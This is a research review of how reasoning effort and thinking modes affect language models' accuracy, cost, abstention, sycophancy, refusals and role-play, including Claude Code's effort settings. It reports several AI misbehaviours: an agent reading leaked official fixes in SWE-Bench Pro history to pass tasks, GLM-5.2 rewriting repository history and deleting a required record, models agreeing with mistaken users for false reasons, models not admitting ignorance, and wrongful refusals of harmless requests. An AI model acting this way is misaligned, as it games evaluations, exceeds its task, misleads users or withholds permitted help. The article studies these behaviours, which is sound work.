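| GPT-5.5 | GPQA-Diamond | High to xhigh | +0.3 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | High to xhigh | +1.3 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | MMLU-Pro | Medium to xhigh | +1.5 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | AIME 2025 | Medium to xhigh | +2.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | LiveCodeBench | Medium to xhigh | −0.5 | 3.3 |
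| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPQA-Diamond | High to max | −1.7 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | High to max | +2.4 | 1.6 |

The two losses are too small to be evidence of overthinking, in which additional reasoning leads a model away from a good answer, though Wani and colleagues describe them as consistent with it.

GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so a loss of 1.7 points is about three questions. The paper gives no estimate of uncertainty for individual problems. The gain on AIME 2025 amounts to less than one of its 30 problems. The MMLU-Pro gain is the most reliable because that test has 12,000 questions, but it took almost six times as many tokens.

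The paper's efficiency score divides the change in points by the token multiple, and a result above 1 counts as good value. The score can miss a rise in the number of tokens needed per added point. For Opus 5 in Minecraft it is 3.2, 3.5 and 3.5 for the three steps, so max effort looks as efficient as medium, although each added point took 2.7 times as many tokens at max. Added tokens per point is a more useful measure for anyone who pays by the token.

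Anthropic's own figures also level off at the highest effort setting. *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026), a post for developers, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored about 53% on Humanity's Last Exam at low effort, at $0.30 a question, and about 61% at max, at $2.23. The final step up to max raised the score by half a point and the cost by 46%, and Martin notes that the gain is within the variation between runs. On 50 very hard programming tasks, by contrast, the older Fable 5 rose from 11.5% at low to 30.9% at max.

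Martin warns that excess effort "can degrade answer quality" as well as add cost, but the post gives no measured case of a score falling as effort rose. According to Anthropic's *What does Claude's effort setting control*, users might notice that with too much effort, the model finds the right answer, keeps checking and talks itself out of it, or does more than they asked. With too little effort, it may stop before the work is finished or miss instructions, which matters for format adherence.

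Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *GTAGym*, found no consistent gain from max effort over high when they tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi-K3 on 150 tasks based on the game Grand Theft Auto V. They ran high effort once and max effort three times, in separate batches, and state that this is not a controlled comparison. DeepSeek's score at max varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.5 to 4.1 points, enough to hide a modest effect.

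Their game normally pauses while the model thinks. When it was left running, GPT-6.1-Sol's success rate on the 103 interactive tasks fell from 62.1% to 39.8%, and the model failed every task that involved following or intercepting a moving target. The test didn't vary effort, but the result suggests that longer thinking could do harm wherever the environment keeps changing while the model thinks. The Minecraft game also keeps running, but nothing in it chases the player.

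A test can also be too easy to show an effect. Saxton (2026), in *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, ran one model 18 times on a small programming task and ten mathematics problems, at low, medium and high effort. Every run got full marks, but high effort took a third to a half longer.

### Two results for gpt-oss

Researchers can change the effort keyword in OpenAI's gpt-oss models while keeping the weights the same. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) did this for both model sizes on a large collection of medical benchmarks. Higher effort improved scores on nearly every dataset. The exceptions were PubMedQA, which asks questions about research abstracts, and MedHALT-NOTA, which tests for false or unsupported answers.

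Raising effort from medium to high produced a small overall gain. The larger model's win rate, which compares its scores with those of other models, rose from 0.577 to 0.587. But the improvement recurred across many datasets and in both model sizes, so the general pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tested the same two models and found that effort left accuracy largely unchanged. Their six tasks included small sums, syllogisms and judgements about cause and effect. They were testing whether the length of a model's trace tracks the time people take on the same problems, and it did so about equally well at all three effort levels, with a correlation across tasks of 0.89 at each.

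However, effort barely changed the length of the traces. On arithmetic, the average trace was about as long at high effort as at low effort. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting acts as an upper limit, and that training determines how much of it the model uses.

The experiment doesn't establish a limit on trace length. Long traces that stop at a particular length under low effort but continue past it under high effort would be evidence of one. Average lengths on easy problems can't show this, because a two-digit sum needs little reasoning at any setting.

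The effort setting may also not have reached the models properly. Gpt-oss marks its trace with a channel name, but Hu and Wang counted tokens between thinking markers of a different kind, so software had probably converted the output. They don't describe the text the models received. They had written that finding no other effect would be uninformative if effort failed to change trace length, as happened for arithmetic.

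### Why wrong answers are longer

Many studies report that a model's wrong answers are longer than its right ones. Hard questions cause both long reasoning and errors, so this comparison usually can't show that thinking less would prevent mistakes.

Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions with 1,000 tokens each and gets 95 right, then answers 100 hard questions with 5,000 tokens each and gets 40 right. Length has no effect on accuracy within either group. But the right answers still average about 2,200 tokens and the wrong ones about 4,700, because most of the wrong answers come from the hard group.

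If higher effort doubled every trace and raised the score on hard questions from 40 to 50, right answers would average about 4,800 tokens and wrong ones about 9,300. Wrong answers would still be about twice as long, even though the extra length helped.

Warner and colleagues found that gpt-oss wrote more on the medical questions it got wrong, but that raising its effort improved its scores. They conclude that difficult or unfamiliar questions lead to more reasoning, and that the extra reasoning doesn't cause the errors.

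An output limit can add to the pattern, because a reply cut off before its answer is both very long and wrong. One model in the study, Mirothinker 1.5 30B, reached the cap of 32,000 tokens in 13% of its replies. Length does cause the failure in such cases, but a higher cap might fix it.

### Comparing answers to the same question

A better method is to compare long and short attempts at one question, which keeps difficulty constant. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, sampled many answers to mathematics problems from three sizes of Qwen3. They sorted the problems by how often the model solved them: up to 25% of the time, 25% to 75%, or more than 75%. For an attempt of length $L$, they calculated

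$$z = \frac{L - \mu_q}{\sigma_q},$$

where $\mu_q$ and $\sigma_q$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct answers to question $q$. A score of 0 means that the attempt was as long as a typical correct answer.

Length mattered most for problems of medium difficulty, where accuracy peaked when $z$ was near or slightly below 0 and fell for much shorter or longer attempts. Accuracy stayed high on easy problems and low on hard ones at almost any length. These results fit a simple account in which the model already knows how to solve the easy problems and can't solve the hard ones by reasoning, so length affects accuracy only on the problems in between.

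Part of the pattern follows from the method, though. Accuracy has little room to vary in a group where the model solves over 75% of attempts, or in the hardest group. The scale also centres on the lengths of correct answers. If wrong answers vary more in length, they will dominate both ends, and accuracy will peak near the middle even if length has no effect.

Comparing attempts at the same question does not remove every confound. After an early mistake, a model may detect something odd and keep going, so the mistake makes the attempt longer.

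He and colleagues therefore also changed the length directly, by training Qwen3-1.7B with a reward for correct answers and a penalty for long ones. Its answers became shorter, and its accuracy improved on many problems that the original model had solved between a quarter and half of the time. They take this as a sign that excess reasoning had been overriding correct work.

But the training also rewarded correct answers, which could raise accuracy by itself, and the analysis has no comparison with a model trained on correctness alone. Also, because the problems were grouped by the original model's measured accuracy, some will have landed in a low group by bad luck and would improve on a second measurement anyway.

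### Tasks designed to make longer reasoning fail

Earlier research had found *inverse scaling*, in which larger models do worse than smaller ones on certain tasks, for example because they are better at imitating an undesirable pattern. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) extended this work to reasoning length by constructing tasks on which accuracy falls as a model thinks for longer.

The researchers argue that such declines may reveal where training has accidentally taught models to use extra computation badly. Because the researchers designed the tasks to produce a decline, the results show that one can happen, but not how common it is.

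The models in that paper date from 2025 or earlier. The 2026 comparisons of effort levels used ordinary benchmarks, so they don't show whether current models still get worse on these tasks. The small losses for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro do not replicate that paper's result. Bogdan's finding that longer reasoning hurt performance on questions without settled answers is closer to it.

### Tasks gained and lost

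A model's average score can also rise with effort even when the model fails some tasks it solved at a lower effort level. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual tasks for eight models on four benchmarks: AIME 2026, GPQA-Diamond, Terminal-Bench (work in a command-line terminal) and SWE-Bench Pro (changes to existing software).

On Terminal-Bench, every model failed at least one task at its highest effort level that it had solved at its lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of the 89 tasks at high effort but 73 at xhigh, gaining five and losing eight.

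Chance alone produces many such reversals. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a task at either level, the chance that it succeeds at the lower one and fails at the higher is

$$p(1-p).$$

For a task it solves half the time, that is 25%. If each of Sol's 13 changes was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, gains and losses would differ by three or more 58% of the time. Sun and colleagues ran each agent task once per level. In a separate test with four runs, they found reversals at rates comparable to chance. They don't claim that higher effort made the model less likely to solve those particular tasks.

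The increase in cost is much clearer. To separate it from any gain in accuracy, they looked only at tasks that a model solved at every level. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sol's average cost on these tasks rose from $0.27 at low to $1.24 at xhigh, and the average number of model calls per task rose from 14.7 to 28.4. In the study's most extreme case, the highest level cost 42 times as much as the lowest. They describe effort as closer to a fixed multiplier than to an upper limit, the opposite of Hu and Wang's conclusion. The tasks may explain the difference, since an agent can always run another check, while a simple arithmetic problem leaves little more to do.

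Turning reasoning off didn't always save money either. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every level, running it with reasoning off cost 4.6 times as much as running it at low effort. It made 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and each call has to process the growing history again.

### What agents do with more effort

Some of the apparent gain from higher effort came from finding an existing answer instead of working one out. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the project's history could contain the official fix, and Sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh.

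Sun and colleagues then removed the history and restricted network access. Sol's success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, and all eight models did worse at their highest effort level than in the original version. A benchmark with such a leak can overstate how much effort helps, because a model that works harder is more likely to find the leak.

Claude Sonnet 5 also did more checking at higher effort. On Terminal-Bench tasks that it passed at both its lowest and highest effort levels, the average number of checking steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. On tasks that it failed at both levels, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5. The added checks did not change the outcome in either group.

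Checks can also miss a key requirement. In one task, GLM-5.2 had to remove sensitive material from a software repository. At max effort, it checked more but also rewrote the repository's history, which deleted a record the task required it to keep. It passed at a lower effort level. This is a single run, but it illustrates how extra work can go beyond the request, as Anthropic's guide warns.

### Letting the model choose its effort

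If the best effort level varies by task, a model might be able to choose it for itself. Sun and colleagues gave models the task description and asked them to pick an effort level before starting. The models' choices were not consistently better than random allocation in accuracy or cost.

The results of He and colleagues suggest why this is hard. A model would need to recognise which problems it can solve only some of the time, and it may not be able to tell from a description. The test covers only choices made in advance, so a model that adjusted its effort as it worked might do better.

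The researchers also calculated how well a perfect chooser would do if it always picked the cheapest successful run. This overstates the possible benefit, because some of the gain comes from lucky runs and not from real differences between effort levels.

A simpler policy did well. It starts at the lowest effort level and retries at the highest only if the result fails a check. The table compares this policy's Terminal-Bench results with those from always using the model's highest level.

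| Model | Highest level only, % solved | Low first, then highest, % solved | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0 | 88.6 | −17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.1 | 83.0 | −8.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 73.0 | 84.3 | −30.5% |

The higher success rates are less impressive than they look because the policy gets two attempts at a task and succeeds if either passes. When scored on the same recorded runs, it therefore can't score below the highest effort level alone. A fairer comparison would also allow two attempts at high effort, or two at low effort.

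The savings are more informative because they include the cost of both attempts. Compared with always using the highest level, the median saving was 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA-Diamond and 15.5% on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, four of the eight models cost more under the policy. The policy also depends on a reliable check. A program can easily check whether an answer is valid JSON or meets a word limit, but many applications have no comparable way to check whether an answer is true.

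## Tests of honesty, refusal and role-play with thinking on and off

An application that can't check whether an answer is true depends on the model to indicate when it lacks the answer, which researchers call *abstention*. In most tests, models abstain less often with thinking on, even where their answers become more accurate.

### Admitting ignorance

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out essential information, such as a question about a dog's dose of a drug that gives "5mg/kg" but not the dog's weight. The main score is the share of these questions on which the model abstains, as judged by a small language model that agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

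Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the non-reasoning models they were built from. The models in each pair have different weights, so the drop could come from the training, the reasoning trace or both.

In a second experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues kept the weights fixed and limited the reasoning of one of these models, s1.1, to between 512 and 4,096 tokens. Higher limits made its answers more accurate, but its abstention did not improve on one set of mathematics problems with missing information and got worse on another. Changing the effort level of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

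The traces contained more expressions of doubt than the answers. When the judge also read the traces, it found more abstentions, but also more doubt about answerable questions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models internally recognize that a problem is unsolvable but fail to say so. A system prompt listing the situations that call for abstention helped both reasoning and ordinary models.

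*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) reports a same-weights comparison on 13 models. Its test has 700 answerable questions about Minecraft and 300 about features that the game's wiki documented only after March 2025. The models answered either from memory or with five passages from an older copy of the wiki. To abstain correctly, a model must acknowledge that the information is missing. Saying that the new item doesn't exist is a *premise denial* and counts as a failure, because the model can't know that.

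The table shows the percentage of correct abstentions on the unanswerable questions for six of the models.

| Model | From memory, off | From memory, on | With passages, off | With passages, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0 | 6.7 | 87.7 | 73.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0 | 6.7 | 83.3 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.0 | 22.2 | 35.0 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 49.0 | 11.4 | 44.7 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 10.5 | 52.3 | 52.0 |
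| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.3 | 0.5 | 36.0 | 15.6 |

When models answered from memory, thinking lowered the average across all 13 models by 14 percentage points. The drop was significant for eight models, and none improved significantly. Just over half of the lost abstentions became denials of the question's premise, and the rest became attempted answers.

With passages, thinking barely changed the average abstention rate, because abstention rose by an average of 11.6 points in the six Qwen3 models and fell by 11.6 in the other seven. In several Qwen3 models, thinking turned many attempted answers into abstentions, perhaps because the models could use the trace to check whether the passages contained the answer. Thinking could also lead a model to treat something's absence from the passages as proof that it didn't exist. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B was asked about copper horse armour, which gives 4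 armour points, and replied that it was not "a recognized item in the game" and would give 0.

The result depends on counting premise denials as failures. When Thakur and colleagues counted them as abstentions instead, the findings about thinking changed. Their prompt also didn't mention that the game might have newer items, and saying so might prevent many denials. They excluded replies that used up 16,000 tokens without an answer, which left only 129 of the 300 questions to compare for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B answering from memory.

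*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found a smaller effect in medicine. On two sets of medical questions, Qwen models were slightly more accurate and abstained slightly less with thinking on than with it off.

### Why accuracy and abstention can move apart

A model that attempts more questions will usually get more right and more wrong. When answering from memory, Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 70% of DeclineCraft's answerable questions with thinking off and 96% with it on. Its accuracy across all answerable questions rose from 23.8% to 38.5%, but its accuracy on the ones it attempted rose only from about 34% to 40%. Much of the gain therefore came from answering more often, and the same tendency to answer would explain part of the sharp drop in abstention.

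Training may encourage this. Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of guessing correctly, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess then earns $p$ on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so training favours guessing however small $p$ is. If a wrong answer costs $w$, guessing pays only when

$$p - w(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{w}{1+w}.$$

With $w = 1$, the model should abstain unless it is more than 50% likely to be right.

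Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding models for checkable correct answers makes them less likely to abstain. They tested versions of Tülu 3 saved at successive stages of its training. The early stages mostly increased abstention, and the final stage, which used this kind of reward, reduced it. Tülu 3 doesn't write a separate reasoning trace, so the reward can apparently have this effect without one.

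The same cause could make the two modes of a hybrid model behave differently. For example, Alibaba trained Qwen3 on problems with checkable answers before adding the non-thinking mode, so the tendency to always answer may be stronger in thinking mode. None of these studies tested this directly.

Successive models show a similar trade-off. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers.

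### Factual errors and agreement with mistaken users

When developers release a model, they often publish a *system card*, a report on its abilities and safety tests. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports how Anthropic graded the model's answers to obscure factual questions as correct, incorrect or unsure, with thinking off and with a thinking budget of 16,000 tokens. On a test covering 42 topics, thinking improved the result by 8.2 points and made the model unsure less often. It also reduced "unsure" answers on a second test, but not on a third test of especially difficult questions. Anthropic therefore sees no clear trend in how thinking affects the model's willingness to admit ignorance.

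The same card includes a test of *sycophancy*, or agreeing with users at the expense of the truth. Anthropic first asked the model directly whether an invented concept was real, then asked a question that assumed it was. Anthropic counted the model as dishonest if it recognised the invention the first time but played along the second time. Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate of this dishonesty of any Claude model tested, with or without thinking. It made so few of these errors in either mode that an effect of thinking would have been hard to detect.

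*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested a different kind of credulity by giving Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-32B sources that contained impossible statistics, with thinking on and off. Sources with plainly bad methods had almost no influence on the models' answers in either mode. But sources with impossible numbers had nearly as much influence as sources with valid ones, and the difference was never more than 0.03 on the study's index. With thinking on, Haiku gave less weight to every source, good or bad, but got no better at spotting the false numbers.

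Other 2026 studies examined reasoning traces to see how a model comes to agree with a mistaken user, but did not compare thinking on and off. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) examined 101 wrong answers and 408 correct ones that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave to users who suggested a wrong answer. It looked for sentences in the trace that strongly affected the outcome. In 41% of the sentences that led towards agreement, the model gave plausible but false reasons, and in 22% it treated the user's suggestion as a constraint to satisfy.

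*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) looks for similar signs in models that interpret images. One is a trace that reaches the right answer from the image, then switches to the user's wrong answer without citing anything new in the image. Such cases can't show whether the model would have agreed with the user less often without thinking.

### Refusing harmful and harmless requests

Refusal tests need to count both how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Thinking can reduce both errors if it helps the model tell the two kinds of request apart, but if it only makes the model more cautious, the model will help with fewer harmful requests and refuse more harmless ones.

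Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 gives both rates for four models with thinking on and off, from tests in six languages. The table's wrongful compliance figures are 100% minus Anthropic's rate of harmless responses.

| Model | Wrongful compliance, off, % | Wrongful compliance, on, % | Wrongful refusal, off, % | Wrongful refusal, on, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
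| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.68 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.14 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

With thinking on, all four models complied with fewer harmful requests. Sonnet 4.5 improved most, complying with 110 fewer per 10,000, and its wrongful refusals hardly changed, so it probably got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Opus 4.5 complied with 15 fewer harmful requests per 10,000 but refused nine more harmless ones. Anthropic found that the extra refusals were mainly of legitimate questions about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, where thinking sometimes made the model more cautious. These differences are tiny, and the requests were mostly clear-cut.

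Later results are harder to compare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 combines the results with thinking on and off when there is no system prompt, and reports 3.66% wrongful compliance and 0.09% wrongful refusal. The rates are 1.46% and 0.47% in Anthropic's consumer app, where thinking is always on. The app also adds a system prompt with safety instructions, so the difference may not come from thinking. The comparison is impossible for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because thinking is always enabled, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

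Open models did not show the clear improvement seen in Sonnet 4.5. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, gave four open models 2,500 harmful prompts, chosen to be difficult, and 2,885 harmless ones. They sampled 32 responses to each prompt with thinking and 32 without, and recorded whether most responses in each mode were refusals. Between 70% and 97% of prompts had the same result in both modes.

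None of the models consistently improved on both kinds of prompt. Thinking made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning more likely to comply overall and gpt-oss-20b more likely to refuse. Only Qwen3-8B was trained to run with thinking off, so for the other three the comparison is closer to Ma and colleagues' experiments with skipped reasoning traces than to a test of a thinking switch.

### How much the trace changes a refusal

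Ri and colleagues also found that they could often predict whether the model would refuse or answer before it had written any reasoning. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state at the first token of the trace. Given one prompt that the model went on to refuse and one that it went on to answer, the classifier ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time. The first word itself was a poor predictor.

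Next, they cut traces off at different points and sampled eight final answers from each partial trace. If a fraction $q$ of the answers were refusals, the disagreement among them was

$$4q(1-q),$$

which is 0 if all eight agree and 1 if they split evenly. After only a fifth of the trace, the average was already below 0.2. Random coin flips would give 0.875.

Low disagreement doesn't prove that the trace is irrelevant, because the first fifth of it might have determined the answer. However, later changes of direction usually had little effect. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance, but in 71% to 92% of these switches, the likelihood of a refusal in the final answer did not change significantly. A trace can therefore look like careful deliberation without changing the decision.

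Other tests of Qwen3 found that thinking made its answers less safe. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the share of unsafe answers with thinking on rose from 31.7% to 40.8% for the 1.7B model, and by 1.7 to 5.7 points for three other small sizes. The increase for the largest of these, 8B, narrowly missed statistical significance. The rise was 5.2 to 13.4 points when the researchers also counted unsafe text in the trace, but this gives the judge a second text to flag in thinking mode.

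*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) tested models on 2,000 prompts from a collection that includes disguised harmful requests. With thinking on, the share of answers judged harmful rose from 35.4% to 41.4% for the 8B model, from 32.3% to 35.6% for the 14B and from 30.9% to 41.5% for the 32B. *SafeRBench* (2025) found instead that middle-sized Qwen3 models were safer with thinking on, while the smallest and largest were riskier. The results may conflict because the studies used different prompts and *SafeRBench* also scored how usable a harmful answer would be, so model size alone is a poor guide to the effect of thinking.

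*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* found that Qwen3 often reasons in its visible answer when thinking is off, so all these Qwen3 comparisons may understate the effect of reasoning.

### Staying in character

The evidence on role-play is older and less direct. *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability* (2025) tested 17 models on six benchmarks, with and without a prompt to reason step by step. Each model kept the same weights in both conditions, but a prompt triggered the reasoning rather than a trained switch. Reasoning tended to lower performance on four benchmarks and raise it on two.

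A closer look at Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct suggested two causes. The model had to solve a problem and play a character at the same time, and its replies drifted towards the structured, formal style of reasoning when the character called for something more vivid. Hiding the reasoning trace wouldn't remove this drift, because it affects the final answer.

Later work has tried to train the trace to suit the character. *Thinking in Character* (2025) generates logical and vivid reasoning for both analytical and emotional scenes, then trains the model to prefer the style that fits. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) scores the trace, including whether it keeps the character's prejudices and blind spots. Correcting a character's mistaken belief in the trace counts as a flaw by this standard, but would count as a success in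 a test of factual honesty.

Role-play can also conflict with refusal. Anthropic found that several of Opus 5's failures on harmful requests involved prompts framed as fiction or role-play, where the model was more likely to write content it might otherwise have declined. Those results combine both thinking modes, so we can't tell whether thinking helps the model spot harmful requests presented as fiction or role-play.

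## Records from products and serving software

Unlike researchers running a controlled test, people who use a finished product often don't know which model they are using, what text it read or whether thinking was on, and the company behind it can change any of these overnight. Their complaints, together with the company's documentation and version histories, are evidence of what requests to think do in everyday use. These records can show that something happened, and often when a setting changed. They rarely isolate a cause, and they can't show how often something happened because few people report the sessions that went well.

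Much of the public record concerns Claude, especially Claude Code. Anthropic documents the program's settings in detail, and users have searched its source code and their own transcripts for explanations.

### When Claude decides to think

With what Anthropic calls *adaptive thinking*, the model decides on each request whether to think and for how long. Earlier models used a fixed thinking budget. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on Hacker News) dates the change to 9 February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out with adaptive thinking as its default. According to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, requests that set a fixed budget return an error on Opus 4.7 and later models.

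The effort level influences whether the model thinks but doesn't determine it. Anthropic says that the model thinks on most requests that benefit from it at high effort, and may skip thinking on simple questions at medium. In agent work, the model usually does most of its reasoning right after a new message from the user. When it only has to process a tool's result, it may not think at all, even at max effort. The model also tends to think less per request as a conversation grows, which is consistent with the finding of Rodionov and colleagues that unrelated earlier text shortens reasoning traces. Anthropic gives no figures for either tendency.

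A system prompt can change the threshold for thinking throughout a conversation. Anthropic's sample text for less thinking instructs the model to think only when doing so will clearly improve the answer, and to respond directly when in doubt. The sample for more thinking states that the task involves multistep reasoning, then instructs the model to think carefully. That opening statement both describes the task and encourages thought, so a developer who gets better answers with it won't know which of the two helped.

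A phrase at the end of a user's message can change how much the model thinks in that turn. For example, an agent program could ask the model to think hard on planning steps and to answer directly on routine confirmations. Asking for a direct answer is unreliable on Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, so for these models Anthropic recommends changing the effort level for that message instead. This feature is still in beta.

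Anthropic states that thinking always stays on in Claude Code for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and the Fable models, and that a saved "off" setting has no effect. Claude Code therefore can't be used to compare any of these models with thinking on and off. The nearest substitute is to compare effort levels, but low effort still allows some thinking and also changes other behaviour.

Thinking is off by default when developers call older models (Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, and Sonnet 4.6) directly, according to Anthropic. A developer who moves from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5 by changing only the model's name therefore also turns thinking on, and could mistake its effects for those of the new model.

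Anthropic advises developers to test any steering phrase by running a sample of their own traffic with and without it. It suggests comparing how often a trace appears, output length, user wait time and answer quality. This would give the developer a rate, which public records lack, but only for one application.

### Why changing effort can discard stored text

A service can reuse its cached computation for a prompt only up to the first token that changes. Claude's effort value is part of the prompt, so changing it can force the service to reprocess the rest of the prompt after that value.

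This can be expensive in a long conversation. Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from storage. At those prices, reading 100,000 tokens from storage costs 2 cents, while processing them again costs at least 80 cents.

Adding a phrase to the end of the latest message leaves the stored earlier text intact, as does changing the effort level for that message alone. A phrase may therefore be a cheaper way to steer a single turn than changing the effort level for the whole request, even if it works less reliably. Stating the default level explicitly has the same effect as omitting it, so it also leaves the stored text intact.

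### The changing meaning of "ultrathink"

Claude Code's best-known thinking phrase has had at least four meanings in 18 months. The table gives the main changes.

| Date | What "ultrathink" did |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Set a figure of 31,999 tokens, apparently as a thinking budget |
| January 2026 | Nothing, because every request already had that budget |
| 4 March 2026 | Selected high effort for the next turn |
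| 26 October 2026 | Raised the turn to xhigh effort in the terminal, on four current models |
| 31 October 2026 | Did the same in the extension for the code editor VS Code; a new setting could turn the keyword off |

In its April 2025 guide, Anthropic said that "think", "think hard", "think harder" and "ultrathink" each gave a larger thinking budget than the one before. But the code Willison found had only three budget sizes, and "think harder" and "ultrathink" both gave 31,999 tokens. "Think about it" gave 10,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 for "think" on its own.

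*UltraThink is Dead. Long Live Extended Thinking*, an independent blog post by Decode Claude, covers the January change. It quotes Sarah Deaton of Anthropic, who wrote on 16 January that the keyword was "now deprecated" and that thinking was on by default. The post includes code from version 2.1.11 of the program, which sets a default budget of 31,999 tokens for every supported model. Users who had typed the keyword in every message therefore lost no thinking budget when it stopped working, while those who had never typed it gained a much larger one, although a model may not use its full budget.

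Anthropic brought back the "ultrathink" keyword on 4 March. Its changelog entry for version 2.1.68 records that Opus 4.6 would now run at medium effort for Max and Team subscribers, and that "ultrathink" would enable high effort for the next turn. High had been the default for Opus 4.6 until then, so the keyword gave those subscribers their previous default for one turn.

In October, Anthropic raised the effort level set by the keyword to xhigh on Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.1. This is two levels above the default of medium on the first three models and one level above the default of high on Fable 5.1. If a user types the keyword while the model is working, it raises effort for the rest of that turn.

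The program shows the keyword in rainbow colours when it can raise the effort level. According to Anthropic, it can't raise the level if the keyword is inside quotation marks or a file path, if a user or an employer has capped effort below xhigh, or if the model runs through Amazon's Bedrock service. Because the keyword also inserts an instruction, a better answer could come from the instruction, the higher effort level or both.

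The special effect of "ultrathink" has always come from the Claude Code program. If a developer sends the word directly to the model, the model receives it as ordinary text. Reports that the word does or doesn't work are hard to interpret unless they give the date, the program version and the model.

### Software that chooses another model

OpenAI's GPT-5 uses a router to choose between a faster model and a reasoning model. The choice depends partly on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the need for tools, and signs of what the user wants, such as the phrase "think hard about this." The phrase should therefore matter most for questions that would otherwise go to the faster model, since the router may send questions that already look hard to the reasoning model anyway.

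OpenAI also said that it keeps training the router on usage signals, including when people switch models manually. The same wording could therefore lead to a different model a few months later, with no change visible to users.

Claude Code can also change models, but it does so when safety filters flag a request, most often one about cybersecurity or biology. If the filters flag a cybersecurity request to Opus 5.5, for example, the session moves to Opus 4.8 and stays there. Anthropic notes that the effort level carries over, so a session at Opus 5.5's default of medium continues at medium, although Opus 4.8 normally runs at high. The program shows a notice, but a user who misses it could attribute the difference in the answers to the model thinking less.

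### The lower default and the complaints that followed

On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default effort for Opus 4.6 in Claude Code from high to medium, which led to one of the best-documented disputes about thinking settings. The default had been high since the model's release there in February, and some users found that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic explains that it chose medium because its tests at that setting had shown slightly weaker results but much shorter waits on most tasks.

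Users soon complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent. One replied to bcherny that they had learned of the new default only after the output got much worse, and estimated that repairing the damage took a day. Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

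Anthropic had announced the change to medium in a dialog box. It later added a notice at startup and a more visible effort selector, but most users stayed at medium. On 7 April it made high the default again. Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, defaults to xhigh. Few people apparently change a default even when shown how, so a company's choice of default probably affects more answers than any phrase its users type.

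The complaints don't measure what medium effort did to the answers, however, because Anthropic found two other problems in the same period.

| Change | In force (2026) | Models | What users or tests found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Less intelligent answers |
| A bug that kept deleting earlier thinking | 26 March to 10 April | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
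| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 | Worse coding, and a 3% drop on one evaluation |

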